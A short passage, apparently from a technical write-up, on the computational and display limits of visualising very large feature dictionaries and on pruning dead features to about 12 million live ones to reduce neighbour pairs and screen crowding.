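In the two larger cases, computation is the first limit, because the program has to find neighbours and calculate positions before it can draw anything. Better hardware or approximate search can remove that limit, but the screen would still be crowded and the reading would still take years.

The simplest way to reduce the work for the largest dictionary is to remove dead features first. Keeping only the 12 million live ones would reduce the number of pairs to an eighth and the number of features per screen pixel to about six.
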